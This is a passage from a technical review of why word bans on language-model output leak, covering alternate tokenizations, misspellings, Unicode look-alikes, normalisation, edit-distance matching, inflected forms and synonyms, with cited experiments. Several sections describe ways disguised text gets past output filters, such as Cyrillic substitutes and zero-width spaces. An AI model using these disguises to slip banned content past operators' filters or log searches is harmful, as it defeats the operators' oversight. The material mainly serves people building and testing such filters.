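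Ayoobi and colleagues also ran a test much closer to a real token ban. They repeated the task after blocking the output tokens that had produced phantom edits. Phantom edits fell to about 0–5% of attempts, depending on the model, and in most models plain copying also became rarer. They conclude that the models could already find proper replacements, but that the phantom tokens were easier to produce. The block may also simply have made the original word harder to write, so that the models had to write something else, as they would under any token ban.

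When the experiment blocked only the tokens that had already caused phantom edits, some models still wrote the original word from other tokens in up to one attempt in twenty. This figure doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary ban. The experiment also instructed the model to avoid the word, and a model that would otherwise write it could leak it more often. A more complete block list, however, might have stopped some of these cases.

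### Whether the model still recognises the word

After a model writes a word from unusual tokens, it reads those tokens when it predicts the next one. If it couldn't make sense of them, the text that followed would probably be incoherent, and a leak would be easy to notice. Several studies have tested how well models handle such input by splitting prompts into non-canonical tokens, which changes the token IDs but not the characters.

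*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks, including school science, general knowledge and mathematics. One condition used a random segmentation finer than the canonical one, and the other split the prompt into single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) ran a similar comparison on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

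| Model | Test | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | English, 20 benchmarks | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | English, 20 benchmarks | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | English, 20 benchmarks | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages, six tasks | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages, six tasks | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27 languages, six tasks | 76.2% | 59.0% |

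The models clearly process most text in this form correctly, although it never appeared in their pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B was tested in both studies and did worse in the multilingual one. Part of that difference may come from the tasks and from how each study drew its random segmentations, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found that further splitting hurt performance more in languages where the tokenizer already splits each word into many pieces.

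The main comparison excludes nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves hardly any other segmentation to test. Banning a word in these languages is also difficult because the word usually has no single token to block. An operator would have to block individual characters or rely on a sequence ban.

These benchmarks are a harsher test than a leak because the whole prompt is in an unusual segmentation, while a leaked word affects only a few tokens in otherwise canonical text. Zheng and colleagues also found that performance fell gradually as they cut the text more finely, which suggests that one recut word would do little harm. The models they tested returned to canonical tokens in their answers, whatever the segmentation of the prompt. A model that has just written " t" + "ime" will therefore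 probably continue normally, and the text will look the same to a reader.

This applies to models with instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to answer requests. When Zheng and colleagues gave prompts split into single characters to base models, which have only learned to continue text, the models produced strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin", though their answers sometimes showed that they had understood the question. At most 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. The researchers' explanation is that both kinds of model treat the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes, but a base model continues in the same style while an instruction-tuned model answers in its own. If so, a base model is more likely to keep misspelling words after a ban forces it to write in fragments.

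A model can also directly connect two tokenizations of the same text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) measures how well the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B predicts a passage's canonical tokens, with and without an earlier copy of the passage in a different segmentation. Without the copy, the surprisal was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8% for the correct token. With the copy, it was about 0.06 nats, or 94%, close to the result for a copy with identical tokens. In checkpoints saved during pretraining, the surprisal stayed high whatever came before the passage, which fits the finding that base models handle alternate tokenizations badly.

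A single leak could therefore lead to more. Once the model has written a banned name from fragments, the name's canonical token becomes more likely whenever the name would fit again. The ban then redistributes more probability than it did at the first mention, and some of it will again go to the fragments. None of these studies measured this effect with a ban in place, but the two findings together imply it.

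The same gap affects attempts to remove information from a model altogether. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) shows that suppression that developers have checked only on canonically tokenized input can fail when the same text is split into different tokens.

### Token lists in practice

Operators who use token bans usually deal with the problem by adding more tokens to the list. OpenAI's current example for "Once upon a" blocks two tokens, "time" and " time". The code looks up their numbers in the chosen model's tokenizer and stops with an error if a word is not a single token there. The older version of the article printed fixed numbers, 2435 and 640. A user complained in the forum thread *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation* that these belonged to the GPT-3 tokenizer, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 1712 and 892. Copying the old numbers into a request to a newer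 model would repeat the mistake behind the failed ban on "assume".

Both forms of the word, with and without a leading space, have to be on the list. In another thread, *Gpt-3.5-turbo Does Not register logit_bias*, a user blocked only token 1712, "time" without the space, and complained that the setting had no effect. Another member explained that the model had repeated a letter and then written " time" with token 892, which was not blocked. Even with both tokens blocked, the model can still write " Time", or " t" followed by "ime", which are the two kinds of leak that OpenAI warns about.

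The developers of AI Dungeon ran into the same problem during the first months of GPT-3. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes how they asked the model for the capital of France and tried to suppress the answer. Without a bias, " Paris" had a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered it to 20%, close to the 21% that the formula for a finite bias predicts, and " Paris" narrowly remained the most likely token. With a bias of −10, the model answered " paris" in lower case, using the tokens " par" and "is". When the developers suppressed " par" as well, the model wrote "France is a country".

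Strictly, " paris" is a variant, because it lacks the capital letter. But it got past the ban in the same way as a literal leak, through two fragments that were not on the list. Closing this route left the model with no other good way to name the city, so in the last answer it did not answer the question.

AI Dungeon let players ban words of their choice. For each banned word, the developers' system searched the vocabulary for every token that matched the whole word, with or without a leading space and regardless of capitals. Players liked to ban "suddenly" because in the game it often came just before their character's death. The search found three tokens, " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly", and the system gave each a bias of −100. The lowercase form without a leading space was not a single token.

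This still left fragments such as " sudden" + "ly", so for words made of several tokens, the system also made the first token less likely. The developers acknowledged that this could suppress acceptable but rare words that begin with the same token, and said they were working on a better compromise. At the time, a request could also contain biases for no more than 300 tokens, which allowed at most 100 banned words at three or more tokens per word.

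Banning even a single punctuation mark can require a long list of tokens. To ban em dashes in the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT, a script in *squash the em-dash*, by the GitHub user sam-paech, gives 54 tokens a bias of −100. Forty of them contain an em dash. The other fourteen cover similar marks that the model could use instead, the shorter en dash (eleven tokens) and the horizontal bar (three).

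The em dash appears in so many tokens because the tokenizer has merged it with text that often appears next to it. In 23 of the 40 tokens it is joined to a following word, as in "—and", "—the", "—which" and "—including". Others combine it with a full stop, a closing quotation mark, a bracket or a line break, and one consists of sixteen em dashes in a row. The banned string is part of larger tokens here, whereas "banned" was split into smaller ones. If an operator blocks only the token for the dash itself, the model can still produce the dash through the others. Blocking those as well has little effect on other text, because the model can still write "and" or "which" with its ordinary tokens.

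Searching the vocabulary for every token that contains the character reliably finds such combinations, but it misses tokens that hold only part of the character. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, an em dash is three bytes, and vocabularies built on bytes also have a token for each single byte. A model could therefore still write the dash one byte at a time, because none of those byte tokens is on the list. The script sends a single prompt meant to elicit an em dash and prints the answer, so it can show whether the ban works in one case but not how often it fails.

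The operator also has to rebuild lists like these for each new tokenizer, because it assigns new numbers and merges different pairs. Some newer models don't accept such lists at all. The developer Schmalbach sent test requests with a logit bias to nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to GPT-5.6 Luna, and got an error from every one.

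## Misspellings, accents and look-alike characters

Even if a ban covers every tokenization of a word, the model can still write a variant with a missing letter, an added accent or a character from another alphabet.

### Writing without a vowel

A ban on a single letter produces many such variants, because almost every sentence would normally contain that letter. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023. They gave it five tasks: write a story, describe elephants, explain how to tie a tie, critique the Mona Lisa and summarise the history of artificial intelligence. They combined each task with an instruction to avoid one vowel, and repeated this for all five vowels, making 25 prompts.

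The model answered every prompt under four sampling methods, for 100 outputs of up to 200 tokens each. The first had no ban, and the second blocked the letter at each step. The third, an existing method called ASAp, restarts the answer whenever the letter appears and rules out the failed attempts. The fourth, Melcer and colleagues' own method, goes back only part of the way.

Four AI researchers who had no other part in the evaluation each rated 25 of the shuffled outputs without knowing which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5, regardless of whether the text obeyed the ban. They also scored how well each output followed the intent of the ban, from 1 to 3. An output got 3 if it used suitable words without the letter, and 1 if it worked around the ban by dropping letters, adding needless accents, using look-alike characters or switching to another language. Any output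 that contained the banned letter automatically got 1.

| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent (1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step blocking | 3.56 | 2.32 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 |
| Melcer and colleagues' method | 4.52 | 2.84 |

Without a ban, the model kept using the forbidden letter despite the instruction. ASAp scored badly because it used up its compute budget after a few words. For a summary of the history of artificial intelligence without "a", it produced only "History of Intelligence".

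Step-by-step blocking never let the banned letter through, but it often damaged the text. With "i" banned, the model wrote "unches" for "inches". With "a" banned, it wrote "The Moná Licá" for "The Mona Lisa". With "e" banned, it replaced the letter with a hyphen, as in "l-ft". With "u" banned, it switched to Russian for "computer science" and for Turing's surname, writing "Alan Тюринг". Another output contained Cyrillic look-alikes.

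These variants tend to appear when the ban takes effect in the middle of a word. After "Mon", hardly any continuation but "a" makes sense, so when the ban removes it, renormalisation amplifies whatever remains, including "á". The model can also start dropping letters that aren't banned, as in a story without "e" that reached the sentence "Today, though, N fnd dffrlt to wk". The model had probably begun to imitate its own misspellings. However, its description of elephants, written without "u", had hardly any errors.

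The averages don't show this unevenness. The published mean and standard deviation for step-by-step blocking fit only one breakdown of the 25 intent scores: 15 outputs kept to the intent, three were ambiguous and seven worked around the ban. For Melcer and colleagues' method, 23 kept to the intent and two didn't. If both methods were equally prone to workarounds, a gap as large as seven against two would occur by chance about one time in seven. If the ambiguous outputs count as failures, the gap becomes ten against two, which would occur by chance about one time in 50.

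The experiment is therefore good evidence that blocking produces such variants, but weak evidence of how often it does. Each output had a single rating, so a low rating could reflect either a strict rater or a bad text. The raters also saw the look-alike characters highlighted, whereas an ordinary reader would probably have missed them. Banning a vowel is also far more restrictive than banning a word, which may come up once in a page or not at all.

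An anecdote about GPT-4 suggests that larger models can do the same. When someone blocked its answer to a question, "two", the model instead wrote "to", "too" and "twp", each one letter away from the blocked word.

### Newer models

*Gatsby without the 'E'* (Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the experiment. The researchers used three models, the newest of which was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rewrite *The Great Gatsby* without "e", its most common letter. When they simply asked the models to avoid "e", the models often deleted it from words. For the final system, the researchers banned every token containing an "e". They also trained the models on paraphrases, kept 20 candidate texts during generation (beam search), picked the version closest in meaning to the original and ran a grammar checker over the result.

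With all of this in place, the Llama 3 version had no "e" and read almost normally. The grammar checker found 1.08 mistakes per paragraph, compared with 1.19 in Fitzgerald's original. About 36% of the words were missing from standard dictionaries, but the same was true of the original because of its names and old-fashioned terms.

The researchers then removed one part at a time and repeated the test on the first 200 paragraphs. Without the training on paraphrases, the share of words missing from dictionaries rose from 35% to 63%, and mistakes per paragraph rose from 0.88 to 26.47. So a newer model without this training produced text about as broken as the novel with every "e" deleted, for which the figures were 51% and 29.26. Removing beam search and the choice among versions made little difference.

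The effect also depends on how common the banned letter is. Banning any one of the 16 least common letters, of which "u" is the most common, hardly affected how closely the text matched the original in meaning. Banning all five vowels made the model output only brackets.

Names caused particular trouble because they have no synonyms. "Miss Baker" became "Miss Bakar" or "Miss Baking" from one paragraph to the next until the researchers chose a single replacement for each name. Even the finished text has "Buccluich" for the Scottish title Buccleuch. This is a problem for anyone who bans a name to keep it secret, since most readers can still tell who "Bakar" is.

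*Learning to Align* (2025), a paper mainly about recognising handwriting, also tested bans on "A", "E" and "L". It used beam search, lowered the score of any candidate text that contained the banned letter, and reports that this discouraged the letter's use. Unlike a mask, this penalty lets the search drop a candidate that gets stuck in the middle of a word in favour of one that used a different word earlier, so the model doesn't have to finish the first word with whatever letters remain.

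None of this work repeats the human ratings of plain step-by-step blocking on a current large model, but the mid-word tests in *Decoding-Level Taboo* (August 2026) suggest that the problem persists, at least in open models. The paper adds that indiscriminately masking every part of a word can make a model produce repeated fragments and invalid byte sequences.

### How a model can write almost any character

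The Unicode standard gives each character a number, called its code point, and UTF-8 encodes that number as one to four bytes (Di Cristofaro, 2025, *Data interference*). A model can write nearly any character from single-byte tokens, as it can an em dash, even if the character has no token of its own.

Four characters that a reader might accept as the letter "a" have quite different codes:

| Character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 |
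|---|---|---|
| Latin a | U+0061 | 61 |
| a with an acute accent, á | U+00E1 | C3 A1 |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | D0 B0 |
| Full-width ａ | U+FF41 | EF BD 81 |

UTF-8 writes every character outside the basic English set with bytes of hexadecimal 80 or higher. The other three characters therefore don't contain the byte 61, so blocking every token that contains a Latin "a" doesn't affect them.

An operator could also block all bytes from 0x80 upwards. This would stop accents and look-alikes but not "unches", and the model could no longer write "café", "€" or Greek.

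### Reducing characters to one form

A less restrictive solution is to let the model write any character and convert the text to a standard form before comparing it with the banned strings. Unicode defines several such conversions, called normalisation forms. They differ in which characters they treat as equivalent.

The Unicode normalization form NFC merges only sequences of code points that should always look and behave the same. For example, "á" can be a single code point or a plain "a" followed by a separate accent, and NFC turns both into the single code point. NFKC also merges compatibility variants, which have the same meaning but may look different. For example, it turns full-width letters, which typesetters use alongside Chinese and Japanese characters, into ordinary ones.

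NFKC doesn't convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin one, because they are letters of different alphabets. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of such look-alikes, which it calls confusables, and assigns each group a common representative. Replacing every character in a string with its representative produces the string's "skeleton", and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. The full procedure also deletes invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, which split a string without changing how it looks.

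The table below shows which variants of "banned" each method would catch. The last column adds a check for words at most one edit away from the banned one.

| Written form | NFC | NFKC | NFKC and skeleton | NFKC, skeleton and one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ｂａｎｎｅｄ in full-width letters | no | yes | yes | yes |
| bаnned with a Cyrillic "а" | no | no | yes | yes |
| "ban" and "ned" with a zero-width space between them | no | no | yes | yes |
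| bánned | no | no | no | yes |
| baned | no | no | no | yes |
| bnnd | no | no | no | no |
| canned (a different word) | no | no | no | yes, wrongly |

Neither NFKC nor the skeleton removes accents, so "The Moná Licá" would get past both. Software can separate accents from their letters and delete them, but some words differ only by an accent. In Spanish, "año" means "year" and "ano" means "anus", so a profanity filter that bans "ano" and ignores accents would also block "año".

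These conversions are useful for comparison but can damage the text. NFKC turns "x²" into "x2". Deleting invisible characters breaks up some emojis, such as the face with spiral eyes, which Di Cristofaro shows is two emojis held together by an invisible joiner. Arabic and many South Asian scripts also need joiners to connect letters correctly. Software should therefore convert a copy for matching and leave the original unchanged.

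Unusual spaces can let a banned phrase through even when nobody is trying to disguise it. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) recall in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* that in April 2025 the education company Rumi found narrow no-break spaces in long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. These spaces look like ordinary ones but have a different character code, so a banned phrase containing one would not match its entry on the list. NFKC would fix this case by turning them into ordinary spaces.

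### How many look-alikes there are

Nemecek and colleagues studied watermarks that hide a signal in finished text by swapping characters for look-alikes. To measure how much information such a watermark can carry, they collected every substitute that Unicode's tables list for single characters.

| Kind of substitute | Pairs |
|---|---|
| From another script, such as Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | 36,066 |
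| Compatibility variants, such as full-width letters | 2,645 |
| Other kinds of space | 600 |
| Remaining look-alikes from the same script | 28,145 |

In English text, the average character, counting spaces and punctuation, could carry 4.78 bits through substitution. A character with $k$ possible forms carries $\log_2 k$ bits, so this corresponds to about 27 forms per character. Many of the substitutes are easy to spot because fonts often draw compatibility variants wider or in a special style. Substitutes from other scripts account for 1.99 bits, or about four forms per character, which gives a six-letter word some 4,000 spellings that look more or less alike. Listing them all would be impractical, but one conversion can catch them together.

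In the study, NFKC removed 96% of the compatibility pairs but left 93% of the pairs from different scripts. It missed some compatibility variants because the Python library used an older version of the Unicode data, which lacked 158 of the 8,275 characters in the substitution sets. An operator using the same library would miss the same variants.

A mixed-script detector, which looks for words that combine alphabets, left 94% of the substitution capacity of English text intact, mostly because full-width and similar letters count as Latin. The skeleton alone left 47%. Only combining the full skeleton with compatibility folding and converting all spaces erased the watermark in all 40 language varieties.

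That last result is limited evidence that the conversion would protect a ban, because the watermark used substitutes from the same Unicode tables that the conversion relies on. The test therefore could not reveal any look-alikes missing from those tables. In *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020) trained an image-recognition model to find such gaps. The confusables table then had 4,666 single characters that their fonts could display, in 1,313 groups. The model proposed 8,452 more. Deng and colleagues looked at a random sample and judged that some were probably real look-alikes, but they didn't establish how many. Because the table underrepresented Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, they suspected that most look-alikes were still unrecorded. Nemecek and colleagues still describe the table as sparse for these characters and for South Asian scripts.

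### Matching by edit distance

A misspelling such as "baned" consists of ordinary letters, so no character table can catch it. The usual approach is to measure how far a word is from the banned one. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $a$ and the first $j$ characters of string $b$. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and

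$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\end{cases}$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The three lines stand for deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. A program fills in a table of these values, starting with the shortest prefixes and ending with the full strings.

With a limit of one edit, a ban on "catatonic" also catches "catatonnic", "catatonc" and "katatonic". It happens to catch "catatonia", a different form with the same meaning. Few unrelated English words are within one edit of such a long word, so false alarms are unlikely.

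Short words are much harder to filter. The three answers in the GPT-4 anecdote are each one edit from "two", since "to" drops a letter and "too" and "twp" replace one. A filter that blocks every string one edit from "two" would catch "twp", but it would also block "to" and "too", and hardly any English text could pass it. The same kind of filter for "inches" would catch "unches", but also "pinches", "finches" and "winches".

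Raising the edit limit adds more false matches and can still miss badly misspelled words. If "dffrlt" in the story without "e" stands for "difficult", it is four edits away, but a limit of four would match any two words of four letters or fewer. Operators can instead set the limit by word length, allowing no edits for short words and one or two for long ones, but misspellings of short names will then get through.

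### Innocent words

Exact matching also causes false alarms if the software looks for the banned string anywhere in the text. A ban on "ass" blocks "class", "passport" and "assume", and the classic example is the English town of Scunthorpe, whose name contains an obscenity. Melcer and colleagues point to this difficulty because their method assumes that adding text can never undo a violation. A ban on whole words breaks that assumption, because "ass" is a violation if a space follows but not if the model continues it to "assume".

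Matching the beginnings of words blocks even more tokens. In one version of the Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues blocked every token that began with the stem of a forbidden word, and every token that formed the beginning of such a stem. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". Because "per" and "la" are ordinary function words, this blocked 2,171 tokens, including "permitting" and pieces of "larghezza" (width). The average card blocked 469 of the model's 262,145 tokens. With Gemma as the describer, neither this version nor the one that checked finished words let any forbidden word or related form through, so the extra blocking prevented no additional leaks.

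Look-alike tables also cause false alarms. The confusables table treats "m" as equivalent to "rn" because they look alike in many fonts. "Modem" and "modern" therefore have the same skeleton, and a ban on "bum" would also block "burn".

Text in other alphabets is more likely to be blocked by mistake. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, is written with three Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so it has the same skeleton as the English "cop". A multilingual service that bans "cop" by skeleton would also block the Russian word. A mixed-script detector would allow "сор" because it contains only Cyrillic, but for the same reason it would miss "cop" written entirely in Cyrillic to get past a ban. It would also flag "USB-кабель", an ordinary Russian spelling of "USB cable".

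### Disguises on purpose

People used these tricks against filters long before language models wrote text. Deng and colleagues trace awareness of the security risk to around the turn of the century. They describe how look-alike characters help messages get past spam and plagiarism detectors, and they show a demonstration website that used Cyrillic letters in its address to pass for Apple's. Di Cristofaro cites later research in which look-alikes disrupted hate speech detection, and research on people who replace letters with numbers, symbols or emojis to avoid censorship. Nemecek and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Boucher and colleagues, which found that a few look-alike or invisible characters were enough to break language-processing systems already in use.

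In most of this work, a person disguises the text and a machine reads it. When a ban applies during generation, the model writes the disguised word, either because the ban blocked the usual spelling or because a user asked for a disguise. The cause affects which defence is useful. The variants in the vowel experiment were mostly crude, and a spelling checker or an attentive reader would have caught them. But a user can request a neater disguise, such as replacing a single letter with a Cyrillic one, and try again if the filter catches it.

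A disguised word can also escape later searches of the text. If a client's name leaks with a Cyrillic "а" in it, a reader sees the name, but a search of the operator's logs for the ordinary spelling finds nothing, and the operator might conclude that the ban worked. The log search needs the same conversions as the ban. It also needs a second check that uses a different method, because a variant that the conversions miss would escape both the ban and the search.

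## Inflected forms, synonyms and other languages

A model can also get around a ban with correctly spelled words. If "depression" is banned, the model can still write "depressive", "low mood" or the German "Schwermut". A filter for misspellings does little to stop these because they are ordinary words.

Much of the evidence on substitutes for banned words comes from machine translation. A translation has to keep the meaning of the source sentence, so the system can't avoid a banned word by changing the subject.

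### Banning words in a translation

*Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods of banning words in translations from English to Czech, using a small translation model trained on 61 million sentence pairs.

Beam filtering deletes a candidate translation from the beam search when the candidate completes a banned word. A threshold can exempt banned words to which the model assigns a very high probability. At a log-probability threshold of −0.2, a banned word survives only if the model gives it a probability of at least 82%. At a threshold of 0, almost no banned words are exempt.

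The score penalty is a finite bias on the token that would complete a banned word. A penalty of 3 divides the token's weight by 20, which lowers a probability of 95% to 49%. OpenAI's API allows a much stronger bias of −100.

Jon and colleagues added the banned words to the end of the source sentence and trained the model to avoid them. To get training examples, they translated the training sentences with an ordinary model and used as banned words those in its output that weren't in the reference translation. Like an instruction in a prompt, this method relies on the model to comply.

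In the first task, paraphrasing, the system translated 50 sentences. The researchers then banned everything in each translation except punctuation and common function words, and the system had to translate the sentence again without the banned words. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with reference translations. Each sentence had up to 1,000 references, so many legitimate paraphrases would also score well. COMET is a trained model's estimate of translation quality. The table shows some of the results for bans on whole words.

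| Ban | Banned words still present | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 46.5 | 0.60 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 73% | 46.0 | 0.60 |
| Penalty of 1 | 62% | 42.6 | 0.59 |
| Penalty of 2 | 46% | 35.5 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 3 | 30% | 26.8 | 0.39 |
| Beam filter, threshold −0.5 | 52% | 41.7 | 0.55 |
| Beam filter, threshold −0.2 | 31% | 33.9 | 0.46 |
| Beam filter, threshold 0 | 9% | 8.7 | 0.06 |
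| Trained constraints, all words listed | 12% | 13.1 | 0.22 |

Replacing up to about a quarter of the words barely reduced translation quality. Beyond that, quality fell steadily, and the settings that removed nearly all the banned words ruined the translations. Even the strictest filter left 9% of the banned words. These were probably other tokenizations or capitalised forms, because the filter compares tokens, while the count of remaining words is case-insensitive.

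Jon and colleagues also tried penalising every fragment of a banned word instead of only the last one. At mild settings, penalising only the last fragment did slightly better. At strong settings, penalising every fragment preserved more quality for a similar share of banned words remaining, with a BLEU score of 32.5 when 32% remained, compared with 26.8 when 30% remained. This may be because a penalty on the first fragment acts while the model can still choose a different word. However, beam filtering did not show the same pattern, and the sample was only 50 sentences.

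The second task, translation refinement, simulated a user who marks words as wrong. The researchers banned only the words in the first translation that were missing from the reference. The strictest beam filter raised BLEU from 46.5 to 49.4 and left only 5% of the banned words, although it had reduced BLEU to 8.7 in the paraphrasing task. Trained constraints raised BLEU to 53.4 and left 8%.

The difference is that in the second task each banned word usually had a good alternative, since the reference translation did not use it. In the first task, the ban covered nearly every content word, including many that were the best or only choice. The gains in the second task are somewhat inflated, because the banned words came from the same references used to compute BLEU. COMET fell slightly under both of these bans, from 0.60 to 0.58 and 0.57.

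### The same word with a different ending

Jon and colleagues read the refined translations and found that banned words had survived in several ways. Sometimes the model used a banned word despite the ban. In a sentence about Congress, it kept the Czech word for "two-thirds" because there is hardly another way to translate "two-thirds majority". In another case, the model put a quotation mark in front of a banned word, which changed how the word split into tokens, so it no longer matched the tokens on the list.

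In other cases, the model changed the grammar. A sentence about the rapper Mac Miller had eight banned words. The model reused four with a different ending and one in an alternative spelling, and replaced only three with other words. The banned "texty" (lyrics) became the singular "text". The banned "depresi" (depression) became "deprese" because the model replaced the preposition "o" (about) with "ohledně" (regarding), which requires that form.

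Jon and colleagues measured how common this was by comparing lemmas, the forms under which a dictionary lists words. "Depresi" and "deprese", for example, have the same lemma. The researchers used trained constraints on a standard test set of news articles and again banned the words that were missing from the reference.

| Model | Exact banned form present | Any form of the banned word present | BLEU |
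|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on full word forms | 9% | 34% | 38.5 |
| Trained on stems | 22% | 39% | 36.9 |

When full word forms were banned, 9% of the words came back unchanged and 25% came back in a different form. The remaining 66% were replaced by other words or disappeared. A search for the exact strings would find only the 9%. The study doesn't count how many words were replaced by synonyms, but COMET fell only from 0.607 to 0.597, so most of the meaning probably survived.

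To close this gap, Jon and colleagues trained a second model with stems, which are words with their endings removed, in place of full words. They hoped it would learn to avoid every form of a word. They describe the result as a partial success because the share of words that came back in a different form fell from 25% to 17%. But this happened only because more words came back unchanged. Counting all forms, stemming weakened the ban, letting through 39% of the banned words instead of 34%, and the translations scored lower.

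### Listing every form, or banning the lemma

For a ban during generation, the obvious remedy is to list every form of the word. This is manageable in English, where most nouns have only singular, plural and possessive forms. Czech nouns have seven cases in both singular and plural. Across these 14 combinations, "deprese" has six different forms: "deprese", "depresi", "depresí", "depresím", "depresích" and "depresemi". A token ban would have to cover 24 strings, because each form can appear with or without an initial capital and with or without a leading space. In Finnish and Turkish, a noun can have hundreds of forms because several endings can follow one another.

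With a lemma ban, the operator lists only a word's dictionary form, such as "deprese", instead of every inflected form. Each time the model finishes a word, a program called a lemmatiser determines its dictionary form, and the software backtracks if that form is banned.

Comparing lemmas is only as reliable as the lemmatiser, which needs context to tell words apart. "Left" can be a form of "leave" or the opposite of "right", so a ban on "leave" that ignores context would also block "left" in "left hand". During generation, the lemmatiser sees only the text before a word, though it may also need the text after it. In the study by Jon and colleagues, the lemmatiser sometimes gave the same word one lemma in a sentence and another in the list of banned words. The translations made without a ban contained every listed word in its exact form, but comparing lemmas found only 96% of those words.

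Stemming needs no dictionary or context, but it is cruder than lemmatization. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers", so a stem-based ban on one would also block the other. It also doesn't connect "went" with "go".

Neither method reliably covers words derived from the banned one. "Depressive" has its own dictionary entry, so a lemma ban on "depression" lets it through. The same can happen with names. Czech turns "Miller" into a possessive adjective, "Millerův", with its own endings, and a lemmatiser may treat this as a separate word. A ban on the lemma "Miller" would then still allow "Millerův text", and an operator who wants to hide the name would have to list the adjective as well.

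### Bans that are meant to produce paraphrases

Some researchers ban words because the meaning tends to survive. In *PARABANK*, Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019) used bans to build a large collection of English paraphrases. They took Czech sentences that already had English translations and had a model translate the Czech again with some words from the existing translation banned, which produced a second English sentence with much the same meaning. They repeated this with different bans and added a French–English collection, producing paraphrases for 79.5 million sentences, about four for each.

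For "How often do earthquakes occur?", a ban on "occur" produced "How often are earthquakes happening?" Banning "often" too produced "What frequency do earthquakes happen?", which is understandable but no longer correct English. In another sentence, a ban on "misconceptions" produced "false ideas".

Hu and colleagues also had to handle inflected forms, since a paraphrase that only changes a word's ending is of little use. All their bans covered capitalised forms, and some also covered every inflection of a word. When the model paraphrased "It didn't mean anything, okay?" with "okay" and "anything" banned, it wrote "It meant nothing, all right?" With "okay" and all forms of "mean" banned, it wrote "It was nothing, all right?"

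People rated how similar in meaning each paraphrase was to the original, from 0 to 100. They also marked sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense. The ratings covered 400 sentences, and at least three people rated each paraphrase.

| Ban | Similarity in meaning | Grammatical and meaningful | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 81.8% | 34.1 |
| The original's first three words, at the start only | 78.7 | 82.5% | 30.5 |
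| One fairly common word | 76.1 | 76.5% | 26.9 |
| Three fairly common words | 66.7 | 65.5% | 14.7 |

The last column is a version of BLEU that compares the paraphrase with the original sentence. Banning one word changed the wording noticeably but lowered the similarity in meaning by only 3.5 points. Banning three lowered it by 13 points, and about a third of the sentences were faulty. Preventing the model from starting with the same three words did almost no harm, presumably because the rest of the sentence was still unrestricted.

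These figures show how well meaning can survive a ban when the model has another source for it. The Czech sentence stated the full meaning, and the ban affected only the English words. Similarly, a chatbot with a confidential document in its prompt still has the information when a ban blocks some of the document's words. In free writing, there may be no such source, and the model can change topic.

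### A refusal without "sorry"

Chatbots replace banned words in the same way. On OpenAI's developer forum, AI.Dev, in *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, asked GPT-3.5 for a joke in March 2023 and got one about a tomato that turned red. Banning "red" without the leading space changed nothing. When AI.Dev banned " red", the tomato turned "bright-red", and when AI.Dev also banned "-red", the tomato turned "bright pink". The first replacement was the same word leaking through another token, while the second was a related word that fitted the joke almost as well.

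Another forum member wanted the model to stop apologizing when it refused requests. The model had answered a request for a person's phone number with "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model" and explained that it had no access to such information. The member banned " sorry" and asked again. This time the model began with "I'm afraid I cannot provide you with a phone number" and said that doing so would infringe on the person's privacy.

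The ban removed the string but not the refusal, and the member acknowledged that it hadn't solved the original problem, since the response now took "a different shape". The ban would have been a success for someone who only dislikes the word "sorry".

This is a single exchange with an old model, and the request didn't fix the sampling temperature, so some of the difference between the two answers may be chance. But the refusal survived because the question and the model's training made one likely, and the ban changed neither. "I'm afraid" is a common way to start a refusal, so it was an obvious replacement once " sorry" was unavailable.

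### Toxic text without the listed words

Profanity filters are a larger test of whether removing words also removes what they express. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web for *RealToxicityPrompts* and had language models complete them. In one experiment, they applied a sequence ban to the smallest version of GPT-2, using a public list of swearwords and slurs.

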